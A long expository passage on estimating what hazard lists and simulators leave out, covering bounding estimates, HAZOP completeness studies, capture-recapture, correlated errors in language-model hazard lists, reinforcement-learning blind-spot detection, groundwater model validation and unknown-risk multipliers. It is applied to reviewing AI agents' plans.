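A bounding estimate has to be pessimistic about both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, and it has to cover the full range of cases. Drouin and colleagues give the example of a reactor analysis that omits broken pipes. An estimate based only on breaks between 8 and 24 inches wide would not be a bound, because a smaller or larger break could be worse.

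Many small risks, each ruled out on its own, can add up to a large one. Drouin and colleagues therefore also limit the combined risk of everything that analysts rule out. Each excluded accident sequence should contribute less than 1 percent of the core damage frequency from its type of hazard, and all excluded sequences together should contribute less than 5 percent. The combined limit also stops analysts from splitting a large risk into pieces small enough to ignore. The same applies to a coverage table. If a manager dismisses 50 independent harms because each has only a 1 percent chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is about 39 percent.

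A reason for ruling something out can also stop being true. An analysis may ignore tornadoes because barriers protect the plant from flying debris, but a crew may later move a barrier for a few weeks. Drouin and colleagues want analysts to recheck such reasons for each proposed change. A reviewer of AI plans would have to do this often, because each plan may use different wells, folders or accounts.

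Bounding is harder with the well preview because it has no salt figure to adjust, so the manager needs a separate salt estimate and a separate salt limit. All four options also work only if somebody has listed the harm.

### How much expert lists miss

Ladkin calls the problem a "completeness question": have you thought of everything, and if so, how do you know? He says engineers can't answer it with HAZOP or with failure mode and effects analysis, in which they ask how each part of a system could fail. *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, 2017) likewise lists the quality of human imagination among the challenges that both methods still face.

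A researcher named Suokas tried to measure how much such methods find. Caseley, Guerra and Froome, in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, summarize the work, which used three measures:

- **Reliability** is the share of all the hazards identified in an experiment that one person or team found.
- **Coverage** is the share found by a method, counting only hazards of the kind that the method looks for.
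- **Validity** is the share of the hazards in accident reports that the method had found.

HAZOP's reliability reached 100 percent in only one of three experiments, and it fell as low as 50 percent when Suokas also counted the events that could lead to accidents and the constant conditions that made them possible. Coverage was 89 percent and validity was 71 percent. In one case, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

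Validity is the best of the three for judging a coverage table, because it compares the list with evidence from outside the experiment, such as accident reports. But accident reports are incomplete too. Caseley and colleagues point out that some hazards may never cause an accident during a system's life.

*Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards* (Park, Pasman and Rogers, 2018) reports a lower figure. Studies that looked back after an incident commonly found that analysts had identified only half of the important scenarios. These studies may make the lists look worse than they were, because engineers usually guard against the scenarios that analysts predict, which makes those scenarios less likely to cause an incident and appear in a study. Even so, a reviewer should not assume that a careful list is nearly complete.

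### Estimating how many harms are missing

Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to count animals they can't see. They catch some animals, tag and release them, then make a second catch. If half the animals in the second catch have tags, the biologists probably tagged about half the population.

For a list of harms, two teams work separately and compare their results. If N₁ and N₂ are the lengths of their lists and N₁₂ is the number of harms on both, then

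estimated total = N₁ × N₂ ÷ N₁₂

Suppose one team lists 12 harms from the pumping plan, another lists 10, and 6 are on both lists. The first team found 6 of the second team's 10 harms, so it seems to find about 60 percent of harms. If its 12 harms are 60 percent of the total, the total is 20. The teams have listed 16 different harms between them, so about 4 are missing.

When the numbers are small, statisticians often use Chapman's corrected version, (N₁ + 1) × (N₂ + 1) ÷ (N₁₂ + 1) − 1. Here it gives 19.4.

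#### A defense project

Caseley and colleagues applied the method to a British Ministry of Defence project in which two contractors competed to supply equipment for a land vehicle. Each contractor kept its own list of hazards. Independent safety auditors compared the lists halfway through this phase of the project and again at the end.

| | Midpoint | End |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1's hazards | 45 | 40 |
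| Contractor 2's hazards | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
| On at least one list | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |
| Estimated number missing from both lists | 11.5 | 0.9 |

By the end, each contractor seemed to have found 85 to 88 percent of the hazards. Caseley and colleagues think the lists had matured. But the estimated total also fell by about 20, and searching more carefully doesn't remove hazards. Different designs explained some of the mismatch between the lists at the midpoint. A different auditor also made the second comparison without having seen the first auditor's results, and may have matched hazards differently.

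Matching the two contractors' entries takes judgment. One listed "Exposure to excessive noise" and the other "High audible noise level", which could also mean noise that would reveal a military position to an enemy. One listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals where the other had written only "Human error". Some entries had no match, such as excessive vibration on one list and inadequate ventilation on the other.

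These judgments matter a lot because the estimate is calculated by dividing by the overlap. If the first auditor had accepted 27 matches instead of 22, the estimated number missing would have been 4, and with 17 it would have been 26.

The contractors also disagreed about severity. They gave the same rating to 23 of the 35 hazards on both final lists. Two of the others were rated negligible by one contractor and catastrophic by the other. Most of the differences had reasonable explanations, such as one design using more toxic materials. Still, a reviewer who plans to investigate only the severe rows of a coverage table should ask for more than one opinion on which rows are severe.

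#### Why the estimate is usually too low

The formula assumes that the teams' searches are independent and that every harm is equally easy to find. Neither is likely to be true. Suppose that a plan could cause 100 harms, of which 60 are obvious and 40 are obscure. Each team has a 90 percent chance of finding any obvious harm and a 10 percent chance of finding any obscure one. On average, each team lists 54 obvious harms and 4 obscure ones, and 49 harms appear on both lists:

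estimated total = 58 × 58 ÷ 49 = about 69

The two lists contain 67 different harms, and the teams estimate that they missed about 2, but they missed 33. The estimate is too low because both teams find the same obvious harms, so their lists overlap heavily. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) cites this undercounting as a known failure of the classical estimates. A harm that neither team could have thought of has no effect on the estimate.

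Shared habits also increase the overlap between lists and so lower the estimate. The two defense contractors worked from the same user requirement and safety standard, and both used HAZOP, checklists and their experience of similar projects. Caseley and colleagues see the common requirement and standard as reasons to trust the comparison, since they make the lists comparable. But the common requirement and standard also lead both teams to think of the same hazards.

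The estimate can also be too high. If one team looks mainly for harm to health and the other for harm to wildlife, their lists will hardly overlap even if both are thorough, and the small overlap raises the estimate. False entries raise it too. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper about tracing links in a library of computer-checked mathematics, shows that if one list is complete and correct, the estimate is too high by a factor of one divided by the share of correct entries on the other list. For example, if one list has all 20 harms and the other has 40 entries, only 10 of them real, the formula gives 20 × 40 ÷ 10 = 80, four times the true number.

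With three or more lists, statisticians can estimate some of the dependence between them. But Theodoro points out that the estimated total still rests on an assumption the data can't test. After checking for false entries and for teams that divided up the work, a manager can treat a large estimate as a reason to keep looking. A small estimate, however, is weak evidence that the list is complete.

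The method also estimates only the number of missing harms. If the estimate is about 12, the manager still doesn't know whether those harms are noisy pumps or poisoned water, so the manager can't add them to the coverage table or decide which experts to call.

### Lists written by language models

Language models can list a simulator's omissions with little effort, so a reviewer could have a list for every plan. Tests of model-written hazard analyses suggest that these lists would be useful but need a lot of checking.

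Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same drawing of an industrial process and asked each to write a full HAZOP worksheet. All four worksheets scored above 86 percent on an automatic measure of similarity to one prepared by experts. Yet only 19 to 37 percent of the scenarios were valid, depending on the model, because a worksheet can use the right words and still describe accidents that make no sense. The safeguards the models suggested were mostly procedures for people to follow. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, and current ones may do better.

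*Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) found weaknesses in the analyses that ChatGPT and Gemini each produced alone. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI help in safety engineering, collects several earlier results. In one, 64 percent of a model's answers contained useful information. In another, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe actions ChatGPT listed.

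If most of a model's entries are false, putting its list straight into the capture-recapture formula will give an estimate that is much too high. Someone has to remove the false entries first, which is also risky because a hurried reviewer can mistake an unfamiliar harm for nonsense.

#### Lists that stop early

Models may also stop before they have listed everything they could find. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) planted security flaws in code and asked models to find them all. One model, Llama-3.3-70B, found 94 percent of the flaws in C files with one flaw, but only 46 percent in files with nine. Almost everything it reported was correct. Code flaws differ from harms caused by a plan, and newer models may continue searching for longer, but a reviewer can easily guard against this problem by asking about one guide word, or one row of a master list, at a time, so that the model completes many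 short lists instead of one long one.

Another precaution is to ask the same model repeatedly and watch for new answers. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates how many items are still to come. If f₁ harms have appeared exactly once and f₂ exactly twice, the number not yet seen is at least about

f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

Suppose that after ten runs, 6 harms have appeared exactly once and 3 exactly twice. By Chao's method, at least 6² ÷ (2 × 3) = 6 more harms are probably still to come. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which uses this method, explains that the estimate errs low and covers only what the same sampling process could still produce. If the model would never mention salt, after enough runs the estimate will fall to zero with salt still missing from the list.

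#### Mistakes that models share

Using models from different companies should help if they miss different things. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, two that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer on more than 99 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

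Models also make shared mistakes when judging danger. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, gave sensor readings to five models from different developers. They almost always noticed when one sensor was over its limit. When several sensors were high at once but each was still under its limit, all five consistently failed to give a warning, so merging their answers would not have produced one. In Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026), *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, five models consistently rated cybersecurity risks lower than 50 human experts did. If a reviewer used such ratings to shorten a coverage table, all five models might recommend dropping the same rows.

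A large panel of models adds less than its size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models label the same items and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine models were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items, or about 50 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. With the same correlation, a panel of a hundred models would be equivalent to only about 2.5 independent judges.

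These results are most discouraging for voting, but a list of harms can be compiled without a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent. Some of that is luck, because each question had only a few possible answers. Still, it suggests keeping every harm that any model lists, at least until someone has checked it, instead of only the harms most models agree on. The reviewer then has more false entries to remove.

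#### Better lists or more varied lists

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake. They apply it to false claims that both models accept, but the same arithmetic works for harms that both lists miss. If the lists miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the harms and the correlation between their misses is ρ (rho), then

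share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 models from five families. Using one method of reading the models' internal signals, they found that the correlation between errors averaged 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. The next table applies these figures to an invented plan with 100 possible harms, where each of two lists misses 30. The last column shows what a reviewer would conclude from capture-recapture.

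| Correlation between misses | Harms missed by both lists | Capture-recapture estimate of harms missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.26 (different families) | 14.5 | 4.4 |
| 0.36 (same family) | 16.6 | 3.2 |

Choosing models from different families would uncover about two more harms. Improving both lists so that each missed 20 harms instead of 30 would help more, because fewer than 10 harms would then be missing from both lists, even with a correlation of 0.36. Gorbett and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their own data, where mixing families hardly changed how often both models accepted a false claim.

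The last column shows that the capture-recapture estimate of missed harms falls as the models become more correlated, even though the two lists then miss more harms.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that needs no expert. It gives each model a statement and its opposite separately, such as "this plan can draw in seawater" and "this plan cannot draw in seawater". If both models accept both statements, each must have made a mistake. The share of pairs where this happens is a lower bound on how often the models are wrong together. The check doesn't catch models that consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

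### Keeping people's lists and models' lists separate

People know things about the town that no model has been given, so a list written by the water manager or a farmer should differ more from a model's list than two models' lists differ from each other. This may not hold if the person sees the model's list first. Siddique argues that engineers who start from a model's analysis tend to look for the same kinds of hazards, check entries instead of searching for new ones, and doubt any hazard missing from the analysis. In Siddique's example, a model's analysis of a care robot concentrates on mechanical failures and collisions, and the engineers who review it overlook how a person with dementia might behave around the robot.

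Siddique's paper presents a mathematical model, and some of its inputs are the author's own estimates, such as engineers spending 60 to 70 percent of their effort on checking. The paper does cite a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

Siddique describes two arrangements that avoid much of the problem. People and the model can work separately, with a lead analyst merging the results, or people can write their list first and then ask the model what they have left out. The second makes better use of the model, which can concentrate on gaps, but the team can no longer use the overlap between the lists for capture-recapture because the model has seen the people's list. A team can get both benefits by first collecting separate lists and estimating how many harms are missing, and only then showing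 everyone the merged list and asking for more.

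## Learning about omissions from the real system

A coverage table can list only harms that a person or a language model has thought of. Carrying out plans, for example in a trial at the coastal wells, can reveal others, but some of the plans may cause those harms in the process.

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for using experience to generate warnings about later actions. The agents train in a simulator that leaves out parts of the world they later act in. For example, a car trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles would confidently keep driving near a real ambulance instead of pulling over. More practice in the simulator would not help, because a road with an ambulance and a road without one look the same to the car.

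### What counts as a blind spot

One simulator state can stand for many real states, as "today's water level, k = 10" stands for both the inland and the coastal town. The agent sees only the simulator state. Ramakrishnan and colleagues add an *oracle*, a person or a better-equipped system that sees the real state and can judge the agent's action there:

A(real state, action) = 0 if the action is acceptable, 1 if it is not

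If π(s) is the action that the agent takes in simulator state s, then s is a *blind spot* when

A(r, π(s)) = 1 for at least one real state r that s stands for

The well simulator's state is therefore a blind spot for the plan to pump 40 extra units, because the plan would ruin the coastal town's water. This is true no matter how many inland towns the plan would suit. The unmapped fault would have the same effect, so the definition covers some errors in the equations as well as missing variables.

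Whether a state is a blind spot depends on the action taken there. The agents in this work have one fixed action for each state, so all experience with a state is evidence about the same action. A reviewer has less evidence about a planner that keeps proposing new plans, because a verdict on one plan may not apply to the next.

The agent also learns more from an "unacceptable" label than from an "acceptable" one. The oracle judges a real state, but the agent can only record the label under the matching simulator state. One "unacceptable" label proves that the simulator state is a blind spot, since the definition requires only one bad case, while an "acceptable" label shows only that one of the matching real states is fine. Suppose 100 towns have the same description. If 20 of them would draw in salt, ten towns picked at random would all turn out fine about one time in ten. If only one would,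 all ten would turn out fine nine times in ten.

### Five ways to collect labels

An oracle can provide the labels in five ways. The table's last two columns give the finished method's F1 score for identifying blind spots in one of the test games, in states the oracle had not labeled. The F1 score combines recall with precision and is 1 for a perfect result. A strict oracle accepts only the best action, while a lenient one objects only to the worst mistakes.

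| Feedback | What the oracle does | Strict oracle | Lenient oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random states, judged | Judges the agent's action in randomly chosen states | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Random states, shown | Shows its own action in randomly chosen states | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Demonstrations, judged | Performs the task, then judges the agent's choice wherever it differs | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Demonstrations, shown | Performs the task while the agent notes where it would have acted differently | 0.48 | 0.27 |
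| Corrections | Watches the agent work and stops it when an action is unacceptable | 0.46 | 0.52 |

When the oracle shows only its own action, the agent gets false alarms, because two different actions can both be acceptable. A hydrologist who supplies a town from inland wells may be avoiding salt or may just prefer those wells. Demonstrations and corrections also cover only the states that come up along the way.

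Random states gave the best results, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues consider them unrealistic because people don't normally give feedback that way. Demonstrations did badly with the lenient oracle because a skilled performer avoids danger and so produces no labels near it. Likewise, the records of an operator who has always avoided the coast contain nothing about coastal pumping.

Corrections are the most relevant to a reviewer. An expert stops the agent as it approaches danger, so an action can be labeled bad before it causes real harm. This works only if the expert can recognize the danger in time. For example, an expert who monitors only the water level will not intervene when salt moves toward the wells.

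### From labels to warnings

Ramakrishnan and colleagues turn the labels into a warning system in three steps:

1. **Combine the labels for each state.** An algorithm starts from the average label and estimates how often each kind of label is wrong. It then reweights the labels and repeats until the answer settles. When the oracle judges actions directly, the algorithm also uses the fact that a safe state can never receive a bad label.
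2. **Predict blind spots elsewhere.** A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, learns which states are likely to be blind spots. Because blind spots are rare, a model could be right most of the time by calling everything safe. To prevent this, the method repeats the blind-spot examples until both kinds are equally common.
3. **Correct for the repetition.** The method holds back 30 percent of the data and sets the threshold for a warning so that the share of states it flags matches the share of blind spots in the original training data.

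When the agent reaches a flagged state, it asks the oracle what to do. The researchers prefer this to retraining the agent, because no single action is right for two real states that look the same but need different treatment.

The second step assumes that blind spots correlate with features the agent represents. The car can't recognize an ambulance, but ambulances may tend to be large or have certain colors. For the wells, a low starting water level could be a similar clue. If no modeled feature correlates with the hidden harm, the method can still flag states in which something went wrong, but it can't predict others. Even a correct warning doesn't distinguish the inland town from the coastal one, but it gives the reviewer a reason to find someone who can.

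### Results in two games

In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. The training version has only good fruit, while the "real" version also drops some bad fruit on the right side of the screen. The agent loses 100 points when the paddle is directly under a bad fruit. It sees the positions of the paddle and the fruit but not whether a fruit is good or bad.

The second game is a version of Flappy Bird, where a bird has to fly between pipes. Training rewards the agent for flying high between them. In the "real" version, some pipes are copper, and the agent loses 100 points for flying high near those because of the wind they cause. The agent can't see what a pipe is made of. In both games, the oracle is another program, trained in the "real" version with the missing feature visible.

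Ramakrishnan and colleagues then let the agents play, asking for help in flagged states. The table gives the Flappy Bird results with the lenient oracle.

| Agent | Average reward | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 12.7 | 100% |
| Never asks | −316.2 | 0% |
| Warned by corrections | −125.4 | 14% |
| Warned by demonstrations, shown | −186.5 | 23% |
| Warned by demonstrations, judged | −373.5 | 5% |

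Warnings from corrections removed more than half of the loss while the agent asked for help about one time in seven. But the remaining loss was still large. A lower warning threshold would reduce it, but the agent would ask more questions.

The last row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on a clean record, because that agent did worse than one that never asked. The oracle had flown low from the start, but when the agent asked about the difference, the oracle judged that flying high was still acceptable at that point. The agent therefore stopped asking there, flew high and reached dangerous states that no demonstration had covered, even though each verdict was correct for its own step. In a review of a long plan, approving the early steps could likewise lead to a situation that no reviewer has examined.

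These are small games with one missing feature each. They show that the method can work when an oracle perceives that feature, but not how often blind spots in real work correlate with anything the simulator stores.

### Finding out which variable is missing

A warning that a state is dangerous doesn't identify the missing variable. In *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021) tried to infer that variable from an actor's mistakes. The actor can be a person or a program, and the observer knows every relevant feature and the right action. The actor may err because it can't see some feature, or because it is careless or unpracticed. For each combination of hidden features and level of carelessness, the method calculates how probable the recorded actions would be, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable that combination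 is given those actions.

One test used a color-blind agent that had to collect green objects and avoid red ones. After 100 observations, the method gave a 70 percent probability to the correct answer, that the agent could see where objects were but not their color. Its estimate of the agent's carelessness was poor, at 40 percent when the true value was 10 percent. The estimate was still worth including, because in a test with a more careless agent, a version of the method that assumed almost no carelessness wrongly attributed random mistakes to extra blind spots.

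In the other test, people in a mock kitchen memorized three recipes and then made 25 dishes without any indication of which container held salt and which held sugar. About 24 percent of their actions were wrong, and the salt and sugar accounted for only 7 of those 24 percentage points. The method identified exactly the right pair of hidden ingredients about 30 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent for guessing. It also inferred that people were mistaking the salt for sugar.

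A reviewer could use such a method to decide how to fix a planner. If the planner keeps making the same kind of mistake because it has no information about salt, it needs that variable, and further training on the old ones wouldn't help. But the method only chooses among features the observer has already listed. If the list omits arsenic, the method will attribute harm from arsenic to carelessness or to some other feature.

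### Surprises in groundwater models

Real simulators, unlike games, don't come with a known answer, but some groundwater models have been in use long enough for hydrologists to go back and check them. Modelers base the equations in each one on a *conceptual model*, their picture of the rock layers, boundaries and flows.

Bredehoeft (2005), in *The conceptualization model problem*, defines a surprise as new data that invalidate the prevailing conceptual model. Surprises occurred in 20 to 30 percent of model analyses. Modelers then have to change their picture of the system, not just the value of k. Some of these changes only correct a forecast, as finding the fault would, so this percentage is not the share of models that missed a harm.

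The figure is rough, and Bredehoeft describes the evidence behind it as "limited empirical data". His article gives several real examples, and its sources include *postaudits* of places such as the Blue River basin in Nebraska and the Coachella Valley in California. In a postaudit, hydrologists return to an old model years later and compare its forecasts with what happened. In *The future of hydrogeology*, an introduction to the journal issue that carried the article, Voss puts the rate at roughly 25 percent and writes that Bredehoeft "asserts" it. Voss also observes that hydrologists rarely use new data to check a model.

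A tally like this can therefore include only the minority of models that somebody checked. If people mainly return to models that seem to be failing, the rate for all models is lower. But a wrong model that nobody checks can't produce a surprise, so the share of models that are wrong could be higher than 30 percent. The figure is enough to show that surprises aren't extremely rare, but 25 percent isn't a reliable estimate of the chance that a particular preview is wrong.

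Bredehoeft sees no ready remedy except to collect as much data as is feasible, using every applicable method, and to stay willing to change the conceptual model. Using different methods matters for previews because more water-level readings would not reveal salt.

Modelers can also maintain several conceptual models at once. Enemark, Peeters and colleagues (2019) argue in *Hydrogeological conceptual model building and testing* that this makes surprises less likely, because modelers actively look for alternatives. A team with only one model is reluctant to replace it, since a new conceptual model often means rebuilding the simulator. In practice, though, no team can develop a complete set of plausible models. Only 33 of the 59 studies that Enemark and colleagues reviewed stated the model's purpose in the introduction, and without a stated purpose it is hard to judge whether an omission matters.

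### Whether passing a test validates a model

Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992), in *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, argued that a groundwater model is a scientific hypothesis, which people can test and refute but never prove, even when it fits the data. They used three case histories, from South Dakota, New Mexico and California, to illustrate the familiar problem that different models can fit the same measurements.

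The hydrologist Ghislain de Marsily and his coauthors replied the same year, in an exchange that Andréassian (2022) recounts in *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models*. They pointed out that groundwater models rest on two principles that nobody seriously disputes. Water doesn't vanish, and its flow through rock follows Darcy's law, which is wrong only in a few special cases. The parameters and the geometry remain uncertain, but hydrologists can test them by forecasting data that played no part in the calibration. A successful forecast justifies more confidence in the model, though not certainty.

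Konikow and Bredehoeft accepted that postaudits are useful, and their remaining objection was mainly to the word "valid". They wrote in *Ground-water models* (Bredehoeft and Konikow, 1993) that calling a model valid "misleads the public", who take it as a promise that the model is correct, however many caveats the modelers add.

Both sides have a point, and they disagree less than the titles suggest. De Marsily is right that a model that keeps passing hard tests deserves more trust than an untested one. But the reply defends the physics of flow, and undisputed laws of flow don't help if the harm comes from salt, which the model leaves out.

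Andréassian proposes judging a model's predictions separately from its explanation of how the system works. The ecologist Hal Caswell noted in 1976 that a model can predict well even if its explanation is wrong. For example, the simulator with k lowered to 5 to hide the fault forecasts steady pumping perfectly for the wrong reason. *Models, validation, and applied geochemistry* (Nordstrom, 2012) gives this possibility as one reason why agreement with data does not show that a model is correct. Another is that the modelers may have used the same data to set the parameters. Disagreement doesn't prove a model wrong either, because the measurements may contain errors.

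Some tests are much harder to pass by luck. The hydrologist Vit Klemeš proposed four in 1986, described here in order of difficulty:

- Calibrate on one period and test on another.
- Calibrate on one river basin and test on a neighboring one.
- Calibrate on a dry period and test on a wet one, or the reverse.
- Change both the basin and the conditions.

The third test would have exposed the bridge model that fitted June and failed in winter. Klemeš later told Andréassian that he had expected modelers to avoid his tests, because those with a product to sell knew they would not pass. A water manager who hears that a simulator has been validated should ask which variable was tested and under what conditions. A label such as "Validated for water level, inland wells, up to 20 extra units a day" would be useful because it would make clear that nobody has tested the water-level forecast for 40 units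 or the salt forecast at all.

### How much risk analysts have missed

Engineers have also compared whole risk analyses with operating records, as Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) did in their NASA-funded work, *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. An *unknown or underappreciated* scenario is a route to an accident that the analysts had not thought of or had not taken seriously enough.

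They used two main methods. Where accidents are few, as with the Space Shuttle, they used the latest risk model, which incorporates the lessons of the accidents, to calculate the risk at each earlier flight, then removed those lessons and calculated it again. Where failures are many, they compared early failure rates with later ones. For example, the early loss rate of the Molniya and Soyuz rockets was about 20 times the mature rate. They attribute a factor of 2 to ordinary reductions in known risks and the remaining factor of 10 to risks that were unknown or underappreciated at the start.

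| System | Total risk as a multiple of known risk |
|---|---|
| Molniya and Soyuz rockets, early flights | About 10 |
| Atlas rocket, early flights | About 3 |
| Delta rocket, early flights | About 1 |
| Space Shuttle, before flight 25 | About 5 |
| Space Shuttle, before flight 87 | About 3 |
| Commercial nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 |

Delta did well because it was developed from an earlier rocket, Thor, whose failures had already revealed most of the unexpected problems. Thor failed on 5 of the 10 launches in its first year.

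The reactor figure compares a 1975 study, which predicted one core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation, with three melts in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. The observed rate is one in 5,000, or four times the prediction. Two of the three melts came in the first 4,000 reactor-years, which gives the factor of 10. With only three events, chance could account for much of the gap, and a standard 95 percent interval for the overall ratio runs from about 1 to 12. The rocket figures come from far more data, with 390 failures in 4,378 launch attempts worldwide between 1957 and 1999.

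The gap shrinks with use. Across the four space programs, the total chance of loss fell by half after about 40 flights, because engineers removed each cause after it appeared in flight. Learning this way is expensive. A rocket program that starts with a 40 percent failure rate and halves it over 40 flights loses about 12 vehicles in those flights.

Benjamin and colleagues turn the record into a rule for how much risk to add. They add none once a system, or an equivalent one, has completed at least 125 cycles of operation and its failure rate has leveled off. For a new system built from familiar technology without much time pressure, they double the known risk. They multiply it by about five if the system has new technology, a tight schedule and cost ranked at least as high as safety, and by up to ten in extreme cases. Many AI agents seem to belong toward the upper end. But most of the data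 come from space flight, so the numbers are at best a starting point for office software or wells.

### A probability that the analysis is incomplete

Fixed multipliers hide how uncertain the gap is. The Bayesian proposal by Everett and Dezfuli treats the gap as one more unknown quantity. They define a completeness factor:

completeness = risk from known causes ÷ total risk

A standard risk analysis in effect sets this to 1. Everett and Dezfuli instead give it a probability distribution, which they combine with beliefs about the total risk based on experience with similar systems. For example, launch vehicles have never become much safer than one failure in 200 launches, so an estimate of one in 5,000 for a new design probably leaves something out.

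In Everett and Dezfuli's worked example, engineers expect a failure rate of around 30 percent from experience with similar systems, but an analysis of known causes gives only 10 percent. The engineers also believe that such analyses capture about 30 percent of the total risk, give or take 10 points, which is roughly consistent with the Shuttle's history. Combining the three using Bayes' rule gives an average total risk of 32 percent. Everett and Dezfuli point out that a manager who looked only at the analysis could accept the system with high confidence when its real risk was probably unacceptable.

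If known and unknown causes act independently, the risk from unknown causes follows:

(total − known) ÷ (1 − known) = (0.32 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10) = about 24 percent

A run of successful operation lowers this figure considerably but hardly changes the 10 percent from known causes. The method therefore takes operating experience into account, which a standard analysis does not.

A company could do something similar with its previews. Suppose previews of 1,000 office plans forecast 10 complaints, but the company receives 40. The previews' completeness for complaints is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. If the preview of a similar plan shows a 2 percent chance of a complaint, dividing by 0.25 would give a better estimate, 8 percent. Unlike capture-recapture, which estimates how many entries a list lacks, this method estimates how much harm the missing entries do.

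The calculation works only because someone counts the complaints, just as everyone notices when a rocket is lost. It can't be done for towns that never tested for salt, because they have no such count.

### What 300 clean executions show

Often the record contains no harm at all. Suppose an agent has carried out the same kind of plan 300 times and a certain harm has never occurred. If its true rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For a rate of 1 percent, this is

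0.99³⁰⁰ = about 0.049

If the rate of harm were 1 percent or more, 300 executions would all be clean less than one time in twenty. After 300 clean executions, the rate is therefore below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. This limit is about 3 divided by the number of clean executions, so the agent would need about 3,000 of them to lower it to 0.1 percent. A single case of harm among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent.

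The executions have to be alike in whatever determines the harm. Executions in 300 inland towns don't put a limit on the rate of harm near the coast. A record also loses some of its value when the planner changes, for instance if it starts choosing the best of 75 candidate plans instead of the best of four. And the executions have to be independent. Three hundred deletions in one office may all depend on whether the same lawyer has a trial coming up, so they count as far fewer than 300 independent executions.

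Somebody must also have been measuring the harm. If the checks would catch only a share d of the cases, the limit becomes roughly 3 ÷ (300 × d):

| Share of cases that the checks would catch | Upper limit on the harm's rate |
|---|---|
| All | 1% |
| Half | 2% |
| One in ten | 10% |
| None | No limit |

For salt, towns that recorded only their water levels belong in the last row of the table, unless residents would have noticed the taste and their complaints would have been recorded.

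### Evidence that arrives after the plan

All of this evidence comes from plans somebody has already carried out, at least in part. It therefore suits plans that an agent repeats many times and can undo. An office agent that archives old files every day soon builds a record, and if it keeps backups, each mistake does little harm and improves the next review.

Repetition can also help when individual mistakes are serious, if the plans don't all start at once. Suppose 20 of 100 similar towns would draw in salt. Starting everywhere spoils the water in all 20. Starting in five towns chosen at random spoils it in one on average, with about a two-in-three chance that at least one case appears before the other 95 towns begin. Starting in ten raises that chance to about 90 percent but spoils the water in two on average. For this to work, the towns have to test for salt, and the regional office has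 to wait long enough for it to reach the wells.

The evidence is weakest for plans that are new or irreversible. A new plan has no record, so the reviewer must rely on the records of plans that seem similar, which may differ in the variable that the simulator omits. With an irreversible plan, the first label recording a bad outcome may come only after permanent damage. An expert who watches the plan and can stop it partway may prevent the damage, but only if the harm shows a recognizable sign in time to act.
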